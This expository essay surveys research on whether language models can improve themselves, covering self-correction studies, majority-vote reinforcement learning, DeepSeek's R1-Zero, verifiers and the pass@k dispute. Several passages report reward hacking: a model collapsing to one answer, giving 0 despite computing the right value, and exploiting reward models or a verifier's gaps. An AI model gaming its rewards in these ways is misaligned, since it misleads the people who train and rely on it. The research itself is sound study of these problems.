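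Debate depends on the truth being easier to defend than a falsehood when someone argues for each. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) gives some reason to doubt this. In conversations with people who were unsure of the answer, language models were as persuasive when they argued for false claims as when they argued for true ones. Falsehoods did relatively worse only with people who were already confident in the truth. Confidence was also a poor guide to accuracy, since 45% of the answers that people gave with at least 90% confidence were wrong. In one experiment, the truth gave models less of an advantage than it gave human persuaders, which could mean that the advantage will shrink as models become more persuasive. These conversations had no opposing debater, who might have restored some of the advantage, particularly by pointing to something the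 listener could check.

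## From 2023: models that judge their own work or each other's

If a model such as CriticGPT can help people find flaws, developers may not always need people to find them. A model that could judge its own answers could do so cheaply and continuously, and in principle it could keep improving without contact with anyone or anything else. By 2023, several published methods seemed to work this way. A model answered a question, reviewed its answer and answered again, and its accuracy went up.

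Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, traced some of these gains to help from outside. In two of the methods, a program compared each answer with the correct one and stopped the process as soon as the model got it right. They ran the procedure with and without this help, on school maths problems and on multiple-choice questions about common sense:

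| Model | Test | First answer | After two reviews, no help | After up to two reviews, stopping once correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | Maths | 75.9% | 74.7% | 84.3% |
| GPT-3.5 | Common sense | 75.8% | 41.8% | 89.7% |
| GPT-4 | Maths | 95.5% | 89.0% | 97.5% |
| GPT-4 | Common sense | 82.0% | 80.0% | 85.5% |

Without help, all four models they tried became less accurate on both tests. Even the gains in the last column don't require much reflection. The common-sense questions have five options each, and a model that learns its answer was wrong can cross that option out. If GPT-3.5 had simply guessed among the remaining options, twice if necessary, it would have scored about

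$$75.8 + 24.2 \times \tfrac{2}{4} = 87.9\%,$$

nearly as much as it did by reviewing its work. GPT-4 would have scored 91%, which is better than it actually did.

It is easy to see why reviewing can hurt. Suppose a model gets a share $a$ of questions right at first, and its review spoils a share $s$ of the right answers and corrects a share $c$ of the wrong ones. Accuracy rises only if

$$\frac{c}{s} > \frac{a}{1-a}.$$

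At GPT-4's accuracy of 95.5%, the model would have to be 21 times as likely to correct a wrong answer as to spoil a right one just to keep the same score. A model that is already accurate therefore has to judge its answers very well before revising them helps.

A third method, tested on writing text that included a given list of concepts, succeeded because its request for a review explained the requirements better than the original request had. When Huang and colleagues put the full requirements in the original request, the first attempt scored 81.8, and reviewing it lowered the score to 75.1.

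They also had three copies of GPT-3.5 criticise each other's answers to the maths problems. After two rounds, which took nine responses, the copies were right 83.0% of the time. Taking the most common of nine independent answers was right 88.2% of the time. The copies all had the same information, so their criticisms could add little, whereas the debaters in the science fiction experiments had access to text that the judge hadn't seen.

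Developers have since trained models to review their own reasoning, so these numbers don't apply to current systems. But that training mostly rewards answers that a program has checked, which is the kind of help Huang and colleagues removed.

### No ChatGPT-Zero

Gwern, a pseudonymous writer on AI, made a broader argument in an online discussion after another participant suggested a way for a model to practise recovering from mistakes. The model would take a valid chain of reasoning, think of an error someone might make, write a version containing it, and then try to find the error and recover. It would have the valid version to compare with, much as the contractors who planted bugs for CriticGPT knew which bugs it should find.

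Gwern accepted that such methods produce real gains but attributed them to computation. The model works through what it already knows at greater length, then learns to give the resulting answer straight away, without learning anything new about the outside world. AlphaZero learned in much the same way and kept improving for millions of games. With language models, the gains had stopped after two or three rounds, and Gwern concluded that there could be no "ChatGPT-Zero" as things stood. Once a model has learned to produce only answers it rates highly, its ratings no longer separate better answers from worse ones, whereas the rules of the game still separate AlphaZero's wins from its losses however well it plays.

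Another participant objected that humanity had managed to start from nothing, through billions of years of evolution and thousands of years of culture. But evolution isn't a closed system, because animals that misjudged their surroundings left fewer descendants.

### What a closed system would need

Schaul is more optimistic. He argues that a closed system can master any ability its makers want, provided that it meets three conditions:

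- Its feedback has to be informative, so not too rare, noisy or late, and it has to stay aligned with what an outside observer wants.
- The learner has to keep exploring broadly enough, because a preferred behaviour can have the top score and the learner may still never try it.
- The system needs enough memory and computing power.

He sets the last condition aside, since he expects computing power to keep growing and thinks that even fairly simple reinforcement learning works if there is enough of it. Feedback is harder because the observer can watch the system but can't tell it anything. The system therefore has to contain a stand-in for the observer's judgement. He thought none of the training signals of 2024 were adequate. A reward model can be exploited, and it is weak on answers unlike those it was trained on.

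Schaul is interested in language because a model's outputs can also serve as its inputs. He imagines a circle of philosophers, starting with Socrates and his disciples, who deliberate undisturbed for thousands of years without going out to observe anything. They could presumably get a long way in logic and mathematics, and they would find many contradictions in their own beliefs, but they wouldn't find out the boiling point of a liquid that none of them had heated.

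Schaul proposes supplying the feedback through language games, a term he takes from the philosopher Ludwig Wittgenstein. In his version, a game consists of rules for an exchange of text between players, which one could write as code, and a function that scores each player at the end. Debate and negotiation are examples. He wants the model to play many narrow games because a narrow game can have a reliable scoring function, while a single function for everything people do with language would be very hard to get right. A "meta-critic" would choose among the games. It could do this after the model has played a game for a while, because noticing that a game has led to bad habits may be much easier than designing one that can't. The model could eventually write new games for itself.

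How much this achieves depends on the source of the scores. The rules of a negotiation can state what each item is worth to each player, which makes the score as exact as in Go. But a model that negotiates only with copies of itself may get better only at negotiating with them. In a debate, the score is usually a judge's opinion. The meta-critic has the same feedback problem, because it needs information about which abilities the observer cares about. Schaul suggests that a set of test tasks could represent the observer's interests, but somebody outside the system would have to supply it. He also concedes that a model that invents and selects its own games would lack well-defined feedback, and leaves this question open.

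Schaul's most concrete example is a closed system that searches for a proof of the Riemann hypothesis. It earns a point for each new proof of a statement in its collection of conjectures, and it can write its own lemmas and store them for later use. A proof checker such as Lean verifies every step of each formal proof, and only proofs that pass earn points. Schaul admits in a footnote that choosing mathematics avoids most of the feedback problem. The example resembles AlphaZero, since the checker applies fixed rules and everything else is computation. Without the checker, the system would have to judge its own proofs, and its progress would depend on how much better it was at judging proofs than at writing them.

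### The gap between generating and verifying

It is often easier to recognise a good answer than to produce one. Anyone can check a completed Sudoku grid, including people who couldn't have completed it. Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Gap*, turned this difference into a measurement. A model $f$ answers a set of questions, and a verifier $g$, which may be the same model, scores the answers so that the low-scoring ones can be thrown out. If $J(f)$ is the accuracy of all the answers and $J(f_g)$ is the accuracy of those that remain, the generation-verification gap is

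$$\text{gap}(f, g) = J(f_g) - J(f).$$

For example, suppose a model answers 40% of questions correctly. When it reviews its answers, it accepts 80% of the right ones and 40% of the wrong ones. The accuracy of the accepted answers is

$$\frac{0.4 \times 0.8}{0.4 \times 0.8 + 0.6 \times 0.4} \approx 57\%,$$

which is a gap of 17 points. Training the model on the accepted answers can then bring its accuracy close to 57%. If the model accepted right and wrong answers equally often, the gap would be zero and the training would be pointless.

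The example also suggests why the gains stop. The wrong answers the model learns from in the first round are ones it accepted. If it would accept them again, it has nothing to reject in the second round. When Song and colleagues repeated the process on school maths problems, the gap shrank to almost nothing within two or three rounds, at a similar rate for models with 7 billion and 72 billion weights. The models' answers also became less varied. A model became more likely to be right on one attempt but less likely to be right at least once in many attempts, possibly because it couldn't recognise unusual correct answers.

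Two of the models gained more in the first round than the gap allowed. Training on their own answers had taught them to present answers in the format the test required, so some of the apparent progress wasn't an improvement in judgement.

On trivia questions, the gap was below one percentage point for every model, although the largest answered 41% correctly. A model that hasn't learned who won an election can't work it out by checking its own guess. On four-by-four Sudokus, only the largest models had a sizeable gap. Filtering the answers of a model with 72 billion weights raised its share of solved puzzles from 9% to about 26%. Smaller models gained nothing, even though checking a grid takes little more than spotting repeated numbers. Song and colleagues suspect that the models had seen plenty of mathematical checking during pretraining but little checking of Sudokus.

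The models also judged each other's work. The gap grew with the size of the verifier and shrank with the size of the generator, because a stronger model's mistakes are harder to spot. This makes it less likely that weak judges can supervise strong models indefinitely.

### Sharpening

Self-training that works at all can look paradoxical. If $\Theta$ is some fact about the world, $W$ is a model's weights, and $W'$ is its weights after it has trained on nothing but its own output, then a theorem of information theory, the data-processing inequality, says that

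$$I(\Theta; W') \le I(\Theta; W),$$

where $I$ measures how much the weights reveal about the fact. Self-training can't add information about the world.

*Self-Improvement in Language Models* (Huang, Block and colleagues, 2024) explains the gains as "sharpening". A model may give a good answer a higher probability than any other and still rarely produce it, because it builds its answers one token at a time and thousands of other answers share the remaining probability. Finding the most probable answer can take enormous computation, but the model can easily calculate how probable a given answer is. It can therefore generate many answers, keep the most probable, and train on those until it produces them at the first attempt.

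One version of their method ends with a model whose probabilities are proportional to

$$\pi(y \mid x)^{\,1 + 1/\beta},$$

where $\pi(y \mid x)$ is the original probability of answer $y$ to question $x$, and a smaller $\beta$ means more sharpening. This is the same operation as lowering the temperature, which let a chess model outplay the beginners it had learned from, but it applies to whole answers. A $\beta$ of 1/3, for example, corresponds to a temperature of 0.25.

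The cost depends on how often the original model produces its most probable answer. Huang, Block and colleagues call the relevant quantity coverage, and define it as

$$C = \mathbb{E}_x\left[\frac{1}{\pi(y^*(x) \mid x)}\right],$$

with $y^*(x)$ as the most probable answer to question $x$. If the model gives this answer once in a thousand attempts, $C$ is 1,000. They prove that any method that only samples answers and looks up their probabilities needs a number of samples at least roughly proportional to $C$ in the worst case. Methods that deliberately explore unusual answers can sometimes do better.

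Sharpening does not make the most probable answer correct. It helped on a set of competition maths problems because correct answers tended to be more probable than wrong ones. But if a model has read a thousand pages about ordinary tic-tac-toe for every page about the misère version, and is asked for a good opening without being told which version it is playing, it will probably assume the ordinary one. Sharpening makes it more certain of that assumption, so it will lose more consistently if the game is misère.

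### Agreement as a reward

In 2025 several groups replaced the few rounds of filtering with continuous reinforcement learning. In *TTRL*, Zuo, Zhang and colleagues (2025) used a simple judge, majority vote. For each question, the model generates 64 answers. The most common one becomes the label, and an answer earns a reward of 1 if it matches the label and 0 if it doesn't. They trained the model on the questions of a test, without the correct answers, and then gave it the same test.

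A maths model with 7 billion weights improved from 12.9% to 40.2% on AIME 2024, a set of 30 hard competition problems, and from 46.7% to 83.4% on an easier maths test. On the easier test, it scored nearly as well as it did when trained on the true answers. A smaller model's single answers ended up scoring more than 20 points higher than its majority vote had at the start, which was possible because the votes improved along with the model.

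The results are impressive, but part of the gain probably isn't mathematical. Before training, the smaller model scored 26% on the easiest of five levels of problems and 36% on the middle level, and it wrote its longest answers to the easiest problems, which is strange if only mathematics was holding it back. After training, its answers to the easiest problems were about a quarter as long and it scored 71% on them. It may have learned to finish its answers and stop, much as the models studied by Song and colleagues learned the right format. On a test of graduate-level science, the 7-billion-weight model fell slightly, from 29.1% to 27.7%, and the other models gained between one and five points, as one would expect if science questions depend more on knowing facts.

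The method works on AIME even though the majority answer was right on only 37% of the problems at the start. Zuo and colleagues explain this by noting that 92% of the individual rewards were still correct, since a wrong answer that differs from a wrong label gets 0, as it should. But rewards can be mostly correct and still train the model toward a wrong answer. Suppose 11 of 64 answers agree on a wrong number, 4 give the right one, and the other 49 are scattered among other wrong answers. The rewards are correct for those 49, or 77% of the total, but only the 11 wrong answers that agree are rewarded, so training makes the model worse on that problem.

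With enough votes, the average reward for a question is close to

$$\max_a p(a \mid x),$$

the probability of the model's most common answer. The correct answer doesn't appear in this expression. A model that is always right earns a reward of 1, and so does a model that answers "0" to everything. *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (2025) proves that this kind of training drives the most common answer towards certainty whether it is right or wrong.

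Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025) observed this in *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, where they used the same reward for longer and on larger collections of problems. On two of three collections, the model matched the best results from training on true answers. On the third, which had 17,398 problems, mostly from competitions, it improved for 400 to 600 steps and then collapsed. The reward rose sharply while accuracy on other tests fell. The model had begun to write nearly random text followed by the same final answer, almost regardless of the question.

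Training on just the 30 AIME problems didn't lead to the collapse, probably because the model soon settled on one answer to each and had nothing further to learn. When new problems keep coming, the model can reach agreement more easily by giving them all the same answer than by solving them.

They found three remedies. One is to stop training in time, which requires correct answers for about 1% of the problems. Those few answers serve as Schaul's outside observer. Another is to take the labels from a frozen copy of the original model, so that training can't change them. This was stable and worked about as well, though the learner inherits any mistakes in the original model's majority answers. The most encouraging remedy was to train only on the easiest third of the problems. Even when they chose these by how strongly the model's answers agreed, without using any correct answers, the model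 did about as well as one trained on the correct answers to the whole collection.

Later work hasn't removed the basic weakness. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) describes a small model trained on science problems with majority-vote rewards. When asked how much sugar to dissolve for a particular solution, the model correctly worked out 68.4 grams, then gave its final answer as 0. It did the same on a question about the top speed of a wheel, and it received full reward both times. The model could still work out the right answers, but training had taught it not to give them.

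*On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) distinguishes two reasons a vote can be wrong. The model's most common answer may be wrong, or the sample may be too small to show which answer is most common. A larger sample fixes only the second problem. *Distribution-Aware Reward Estimation for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that voting discards every answer except the most common one, even when the correct answer came second. It uses more of the information in the full set of answers, which can help if the vote is close but still relies on the model's own answers.

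*Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) addresses the first problem by using a tool to check the answers before the vote, which gives the model some feedback from outside itself. A popular wrong answer can then lose the vote instead of gaining a larger share each round.

### Absolute Zero and its code executor

Absolute Zero, a method that Zhao and colleagues published in 2025, is probably the closest thing so far to a ChatGPT-Zero. As Shafayat and colleagues describe it, a language model generates programming problems of a suitable difficulty, solves them and learns from the results by reinforcement learning. The method uses no problems written by people, but the "zero" applies only to this stage of training, because the model has already been trained on a great deal of human code.

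Absolute Zero includes a code executor, a program that runs the model's code and returns the output. Suppose the model writes a line of Python that sorts the words "apple" and "Zebra", and then has to predict the output. If it wrongly predicts as if Python ignored case, most of its attempts will put "apple" first, and a majority vote among them would reward the mistake. The executor's output corrects the mistake by putting "Zebra" first, because Python sorts capitals before lowercase letters.

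In Schaul's terms, the model writes its own language games and the executor scores them. This is a tight feedback loop with a real domain, even though it involves no people and no data from outside the computer. The feedback is limited to that domain, so it can show what a program does but not whether anyone would want it.

### A critic that has seen the answer

If a judge needs information more than skill, giving a mediocre judge more information should improve it. Choudhury and Sodhi (2024), in *Better than Your Teacher*, tested this with ALFWorld, a text game set in a simulated household. The player has 30 actions to complete a task such as finding a mug, heating it and putting it in a cabinet.

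Their student was a model with 8 billion weights, which first learned to imitate demonstrations. It then succeeded in 65.7% of unfamiliar games. GPT-4o, a much larger model, had exactly the same success rate when it played the game itself. Training then went as follows:

1. The student plays a set of training games.
2. GPT-4o looks at the games the student failed. It also receives privileged information, which includes where the objects are and the best actions to take.
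3. It picks out the important mistakes and writes better reasoning and a better action for each, without giving away what it has been told.
4. The student trains on these corrections and plays again.

Without privileged information, the student succeeded in 91.0% of unfamiliar games after one round, and its best version reached 91.8%, far above its teacher. It had learned where to look. For example, GPT-4o was told that a missing phone was on a desk, and wrote that phones are often on desks, so it makes sense to search there before opening every drawer. GPT-4o had already learned from internet text where people keep things, but those patterns didn't quite match the simulated household.

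Choudhury and Sodhi then replaced GPT-4o as the teacher with a copy of the student that had the same privileged information, such as where the mug was. The student reached 82.1% after one round and 91.8% after two, as high as with GPT-4o. In this game, GPT-4o's extra ability added almost nothing once the weaker teacher had that information.

The critic also had to limit how much it used the information. When it used very little, the student reached 73.1% after one round, and when it used a moderate amount, the student reached 91%. When the critic mentioned the information freely, the student fell to 5.22%, far worse than before training. Advice to go straight to the second drawer because the watch is there is correct, but the student can't see into the drawer, so it can't apply the same reasoning in the next house.

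Skill mattered more on tasks that involve commands for managing files, where the privileged information was the correct command. A student with 70 billion weights improved from 60.3% to 71.8%, just above GPT-4o's 71.3%, while one with 8 billion weights reached 49.9%. Choudhury and Sodhi note that some tasks may require a strong teacher to make good use of the information.

This method relies heavily on outside information. The student acts in the game throughout, the critic's input includes which attempts failed, and the privileged information comes from a simulator that tracks the contents of every drawer. Although general knowledge and knowledge of the task usually go together in an expert, an evaluator with less general knowledge than the model can still teach it a great deal if given the right facts about the task.

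STaR, a simpler method, uses the same principle. According to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), a model that can't solve a problem may still be able to write a plausible explanation when given the correct answer, and can then learn from that explanation.

### Judges for work that no program can check

Many valuable answers, such as medical advice, can't be run or looked up in a simulator. A common approach is to give an AI judge a rubric, a checklist of what a good answer to that particular question should contain. If $c_i$ is 1 when the judge finds that an answer meets criterion $i$ and 0 otherwise, and $w_i$ is the importance of that criterion, the reward is

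$$r = \frac{\sum_i w_i c_i}{\sum_i w_i}.$$

For a question about chest pain, the rubric might give 5 points for advising emergency care, 2 for asking how long the pain has lasted and 1 for avoiding jargon. An answer that does everything except ask about the duration earns 6/8, or 0.75.

The rubric contains the knowledge of what good advice on chest pain looks like, so the judge now only has to recognise whether the answer includes it. The quality of the training therefore depends heavily on who wrote the rubric and what they knew. In *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025), Gunjal and colleagues had a strong model write rubrics for medical and scientific questions, using reference answers. Training on these rubrics worked better than training on an AI judge's single overall rating.

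A rubric describes the goal but can leave things out. An answer could earn every point on the chest-pain rubric and still recommend a dangerous drug. If exploiting an omission raises the reward, reinforcement learning will train the model to do it, as happened when Wen and colleagues rewarded programs for passing only the two easiest tests. Scoring an answer against a rubric also doesn't show whether the patient got better.

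A mathematical proof in ordinary language is either valid or not, whatever anyone thinks of it, but a program such as Lean can check it only after someone has translated it into formal code. *DeepSeekMath-V2* (2025) describes a model that the Chinese company DeepSeek trained to check proofs without that translation. Rewarding correct final answers wasn't enough, because a model can reach the right number by bad reasoning, and many problems ask for a proof instead of a number.

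DeepSeek first trained the verifier on human grades. It collected about 17,500 competition problems that require proofs, had a model attempt them, and asked mathematical experts to grade a sample of the attempts. A complete and rigorous proof got 1, a sound proof with minor errors or gaps got 0.5, and a fundamentally flawed one got 0. The verifier learned to write an analysis of each proof and predict the expert's grade.

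A verifier trained only on grades can give the right grade but invent the reasons for it, much as CriticGPT sometimes invented bugs. DeepSeek therefore also had experts grade the verifier's written analyses, and trained another model to check whether the flaws described in an analysis existed. It then used the improved verifier to reward a model for writing proofs. That model also had to assess its own proof, and it received a higher reward for admitting a flaw than for claiming that a bad proof was correct.

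As the proofs got harder, the experts became too slow at grading them. DeepSeek had the verifier analyse each new proof many times, with further checks on any flaw it reported. A proof got a low grade if enough analyses agreed on that grade and the checks confirmed the flaws. It got full marks if no flaw was confirmed. In the last rounds of training, these automatic grades replaced human ones. Using a lot of computation per problem, the final system solved five of the six problems at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad and scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam, a notoriously difficult undergraduate competition.

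This is by far the best result here for a model that judges model-written work, and it differs from majority voting in two respects. First, the verifier learned from the experts' grades what mathematicians count as a rigorous proof, which it couldn't have learned from agreement among its own answers. Second, when it reports a flaw, it points to a particular step, which is easier to check than the whole proof. But unlike a formal checker, which would reject any proof with a gap, the verifier may consistently overlook a certain kind of gap. A proof with that gap will then get full marks however many times the verifier reads it, and the model that writes the proofs will learn to leave such gaps.

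## From 2024: training on outcomes that can be checked

In 2023, two members of an online forum argued about whether language models could become generally intelligent through practice, as AlphaZero had mastered chess. One, a sceptic, couldn't think of a suitable game. AlphaZero learned who had won as soon as a game ended, but the sceptic saw no way to give a language model useful, immediate feedback on a maths problem, and expected people to go on judging its answers. The other suggested programming exercises, with the score as the reward, and thought the main obstacle was money. The sceptic also doubted that practising one task would improve a model at others, since a model that practised chess would presumably get no better at a law school admission test.

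The doubt about feedback was out of date within about a year. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, which writes out a long chain of reasoning before it answers. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) attributes the advances of o1 and similar models in mathematics and programming mainly to reinforcement learning on answers that a program can check. Earlier, in the summer of 2024, DeepMind's AlphaProof had become the first program to reach medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. According to *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (Silver and Sutton), AlphaProof started with about a hundred thousand formal proofs by human mathematicians, then generated a hundred million more while interacting with a formal proving system. The doubt about narrowness is harder to settle, because it depends on how far such training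 carries over to work that no program can check.

### How DeepSeek trained R1-Zero

*DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes how DeepSeek trained R1-Zero. DeepSeek started from a pretrained model and skipped the usual stage of imitating worked solutions, because it suspected that human habits of reasoning would limit what the model tried. It instructed the model to write its reasoning and then its answer, with markers around each. A program then computed a reward that gave equal weight to accuracy and to proper use of the markers. The program checked accuracy by comparing a final number with the known answer or by running code on test cases. DeepSeek avoided reward models for these tasks because a language model can learn to exploit them during large-scale training.

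In each training step, the model made 16 attempts at each of 32 questions. Over 10,400 steps, it made 5.3 million attempts, about as many as the games AlphaGo Zero played against itself. On the AIME 2024 competition problems, the share of correct attempts rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Taking the most common of several answers to each problem raised accuracy to 86.7%, far above the average human contestant's score. By the end of 2025, DeepSeek had the proof-writing model that solved five of six Olympiad problems.

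R1-Zero's answers grew to thousands of tokens as it learned to check its work and try alternatives. While solving one equation, an intermediate version wrote "Wait, wait" and went back over its steps. R1-Zero also mixed English and Chinese within answers, since nothing in the reward discouraged this. For R1, a more readable successor, DeepSeek added a reward for keeping to one language, which made the model perform slightly worse. DeepSeek also used reward models for questions without a checkable answer, but only in the last 400 steps of training, because the model could start to exploit them with longer training. R1-Zero had trained on checked answers for 26 times as many steps.

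### Eight answers to one question

The method compares several answers to the same question:

1. The model writes $G$ answers.
2. A verifier gives each answer a reward $r_i$, for example 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong.
3. The training program turns each reward into an advantage, which measures how much better the answer did than the group:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}.$$

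4. The program adjusts the weights to increase the average over the group of

$$\min\big(\rho_i A_i,\ \text{clip}(\rho_i,\, 1-\varepsilon,\, 1+\varepsilon)\, A_i\big),$$

where $\rho_i$ is the probability of answer $i$ under the new weights divided by its probability when the model wrote it. The clip function holds this ratio between $1-\varepsilon$ and $1+\varepsilon$, so the program gains nothing by making a good answer more than a little likelier in one go. A further term penalises drift from a reference copy of the model.

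5. The model answers the next questions with its new weights.

Suppose 2 of 8 answers are right. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each right answer gets an advantage of about +1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. A right answer gets +2.65 if it is the only one and +0.38 if it is one of seven, so rare successes count for more. The advantage applies to the whole answer, so an unnecessary detour in a right answer is reinforced as much as the steps that mattered, at least until other answers succeed without it.

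If all eight answers are wrong, every reward equals the mean, every advantage is zero, and the model learns nothing from the verifier. This happens most of the time on hard problems. If the model succeeds once in 1,000 attempts, the chance that a group of eight contains a success is

$$1 - 0.999^8 \approx 0.8\%,$$

so only about one group in 125 is any use. For a solution with 20 steps, where the model picks the right step half the time, complete success comes about once in a million attempts, or once in 130,000 groups. The reward can't show that an answer got 19 of the 20 steps right. *Post-Training with Policy Gradients* (2026) proves a general result of this sort: in the worst case, any method that learns from such rewards may need exponentially many checked answers to improve much on the pretrained model.

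Pretraining therefore has to make a model capable of succeeding sometimes before the feedback loop can improve it. The amount of information in the rewards also suggests how much R1-Zero depended on the text it was trained on. At one bit each, 5.3 million rewards carry at most two-thirds of a megabyte, about the size of one novel in plain text. The rest of the model's ability after training must have come from text, including the questions, or from computation, as most of AlphaZero's skill did.

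### The dispute over pass@k

If reinforcement learning only works on answers the model already gives now and then, it may only make them more frequent. Yue and colleagues tested this with a measure called pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in $k$ attempts. For a single problem that the model solves with probability $p$,

$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - (1-p)^k.$$

On a test with two problems, a model might solve one in 20% of attempts and the other in 2% before training. After training, it might solve the first in 80% of attempts and never solve the second. Its average accuracy on a single attempt would rise from 11% to 40%. But with 256 attempts at each problem, the original model would almost certainly solve both, and the trained model would solve only the first.

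Yue and colleagues found roughly this pattern in mathematics, programming and visual reasoning. The trained models did better with one or a few attempts, but their base models, the versions from before the reinforcement learning, overtook them as the number of attempts grew. With 128 attempts on one set of maths problems, a base model with 32 billion weights was about 9 points ahead. In another experiment, training raised accuracy on the training problems from 26.1% to 42.5%, while pass@256, the share of problems solved at least once in 256 attempts, steadily fell. A base model could also solve nearly all the problems that its trained version could, and it assigned fairly high probability to the trained model's solutions.

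Lucky guesses complicate this measure. An AIME answer is always a whole number from 0 to 999, so 256 random guesses have about a 23% chance of including the right one. Yue and colleagues therefore read the base model's reasoning on the AIME problems it rarely solved. For five of the six problems they could judge, at least one solution had sound reasoning. Guessing can't explain the programming results either, since passing a full set of tests by luck is almost impossible.

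They also tested a model trained on the written reasoning of a stronger model, a technique called distillation. It solved more problems than its base model, however many attempts each was allowed. In this comparison, training on written reasoning extended what the model could do, whereas training on outcomes only made it more reliable.

Reliability matters a lot to someone who asks a question once, because a correct answer among 256 is useless unless the user can pick it out. Training on checked answers moves some of the verifier's knowledge into the model. Still, if the findings of Yue and colleagues hold for reinforcement learning in general, this kind of feedback loop can't take a language model beyond what pretraining made possible. They didn't claim this limit was general, and suggested that longer training, better exploration or many rounds of interaction with an environment might still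 produce new abilities.

### At the edge of what a model can do

Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025), in *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, tried to settle the question by controlling all of the models' training data. (This is a different Yue from the one cited earlier.) They generated arithmetic word problems and pretrained small models on those that needed 2 to 10 operations. Reinforcement learning made the models more accurate on problems in this range but didn't raise pass@128, whichever problems it used, which matches the pass@k study. Reinforcement learning on problems with 11 to 14 operations, which the models could occasionally solve, raised pass@128 by up to 42 points on problems longer than those in pretraining, including some with 15 to 20 operations that the base model could hardly ever solve. Training on problems that were far too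 hard didn't have this effect.

They also changed the setting of the problems, for example from animals in a zoo to teachers in a school, and used the new setting in half of the practice problems. If the new setting had made up 0.1% or less of the pretraining text, practice didn't help the models solve problems there. If it had made up 1%, even if only in the simplest problems, practice helped them solve problems with as many as 20 operations. In this experiment, a tight feedback loop helped only when the pretraining text had included enough about the domain, and 1% was enough.

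Qu (2026), in *Primitives and Paths*, found that models that reliably performed every operation could still fail to improve, because they never happened to combine the operations into a complete solution during training. A modest number of worked examples of how to combine them fixed this.

*New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) argues that reinforcement learning creates new abilities by improving their component skills. The 20-step problem shows how this might work. A model that gets each step right half the time will almost never solve it, even in 256 attempts. If practice on shorter problems raises its success on each step to 90%, it will solve the long problem in $0.9^{20} \approx 12\%$ of attempts. The model has only become more reliable at things it could already do, but it can now solve a problem that was practically impossible for it. *h1* (2025) reports a real case. Models that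 practised on longer and longer chains of school maths problems did much better than the original model on chains longer than any in training, even when both had 128 attempts.

So I wouldn't treat "new ability" and "better selection" as opposites.

 Over a long enough problem, one turns into the other.

A few dozen worked solutions from a teacher can also help reinforcement learning reach problems that a model never solves on its own. In *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026) gave five models 256 attempts at each training problem to find those at or just past the limit of their ability. In each of three rounds, they picked 20 of these problems, trained the model on the teacher's solutions and then returned to ordinary reinforcement learning. On competition maths, this raised pass@256 by an average of 9.8 points over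 the base models, while reinforcement learning alone lowered it by 0.5 points.

*Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (Chen, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) attributes the fall in pass@256 to continued training on problems the model already solves some of the time. A model that gets one answer in eight right will almost certainly solve the problem within 256 attempts, so more training on that problem can't raise pass@256. It can make the model's answers less varied, which lowers pass@256 on other problems. In the paper's training run, the last 15 of 20 passes through the training problems raised accuracy on two harder tests from 37.3% to 37.7% and cut pass@256 from 75.2% to 70.6%.

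They then trained only on problems where all eight answers had failed. The model can learn from these if a wrong answer earns −1 and the program skips the comparison with the group, because it then learns to avoid what it has tried and shifts towards other answers. Pass@256 rose above the base model's on the difficult tests. They also found that some problems the base model had failed 256 times became solvable during ordinary training, though more problems stopped being solvable. Some of these changes could be luck, since a model that solves a problem once in 1,000 attempts will fail 256 times in a row 77% of the time. A refined version of their method raised pass@256 above the base model's by 10 points (three of 30 problems) on AIME 2025, but by less than half a point on two other tests and not at all on a fourth.

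Longer training seems to help a little. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) describes a model that had apparently stopped improving. Another 2,000 steps of training raised its accuracy from 30.0% to 40.8%, even with answers in the wrong format accepted. But in a separate test on school maths, a small model got 29 problems right only after reinforcement learning, and its base model could solve all of them within 64 attempts.

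Studies of the models' internal workings also reach different conclusions. *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* (2026) concludes that the training changes which answers the model gives but not how it represents arithmetic errors. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) found 13 internal features that had no detectable link to reasoning early in training but a clear one by the end. Both could be right, since they examined different things.

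Yue and colleagues hoped for training with many rounds of interaction, and this has produced some encouraging results. *KARL* (2026) reports that an agent trained this way scored higher with two attempts than its base model did with sixteen. But sixteen attempts is a weak test of what the base model could do, because the base models in the pass@k study often needed dozens or hundreds to catch up.

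### Rewards from a coin toss

Other experiments raised the possibility that the verifier hardly matters. In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a maths model from the Chinese company Alibaba, with rewards assigned at random. Its accuracy on a standard maths test rose by 21.4 percentage points, compared with 29.1 when the rewards were correct.

A random reward conveys no information about the answer, so the model can't have learned any mathematics from it. Shao and colleagues attribute the gain to the clip function. With $\varepsilon = 0.2$, for example, a token with a probability of 2% can rise only to 2.4% before the limit applies. A token with a probability of 90% has a limit of 108%, which it can never reach. Random increases and decreases should cancel out on average, but the limit restricts increases more for rare tokens than for common ones, so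 the model shifts towards what it already tends to do. This model often reasoned by writing computer code, without running it, which happened to work well on these problems. The share of answers that did this rose from 65% to over 90%. Other families of models, such as Llama 3 and OLMo 2, often gained nothing from random rewards.

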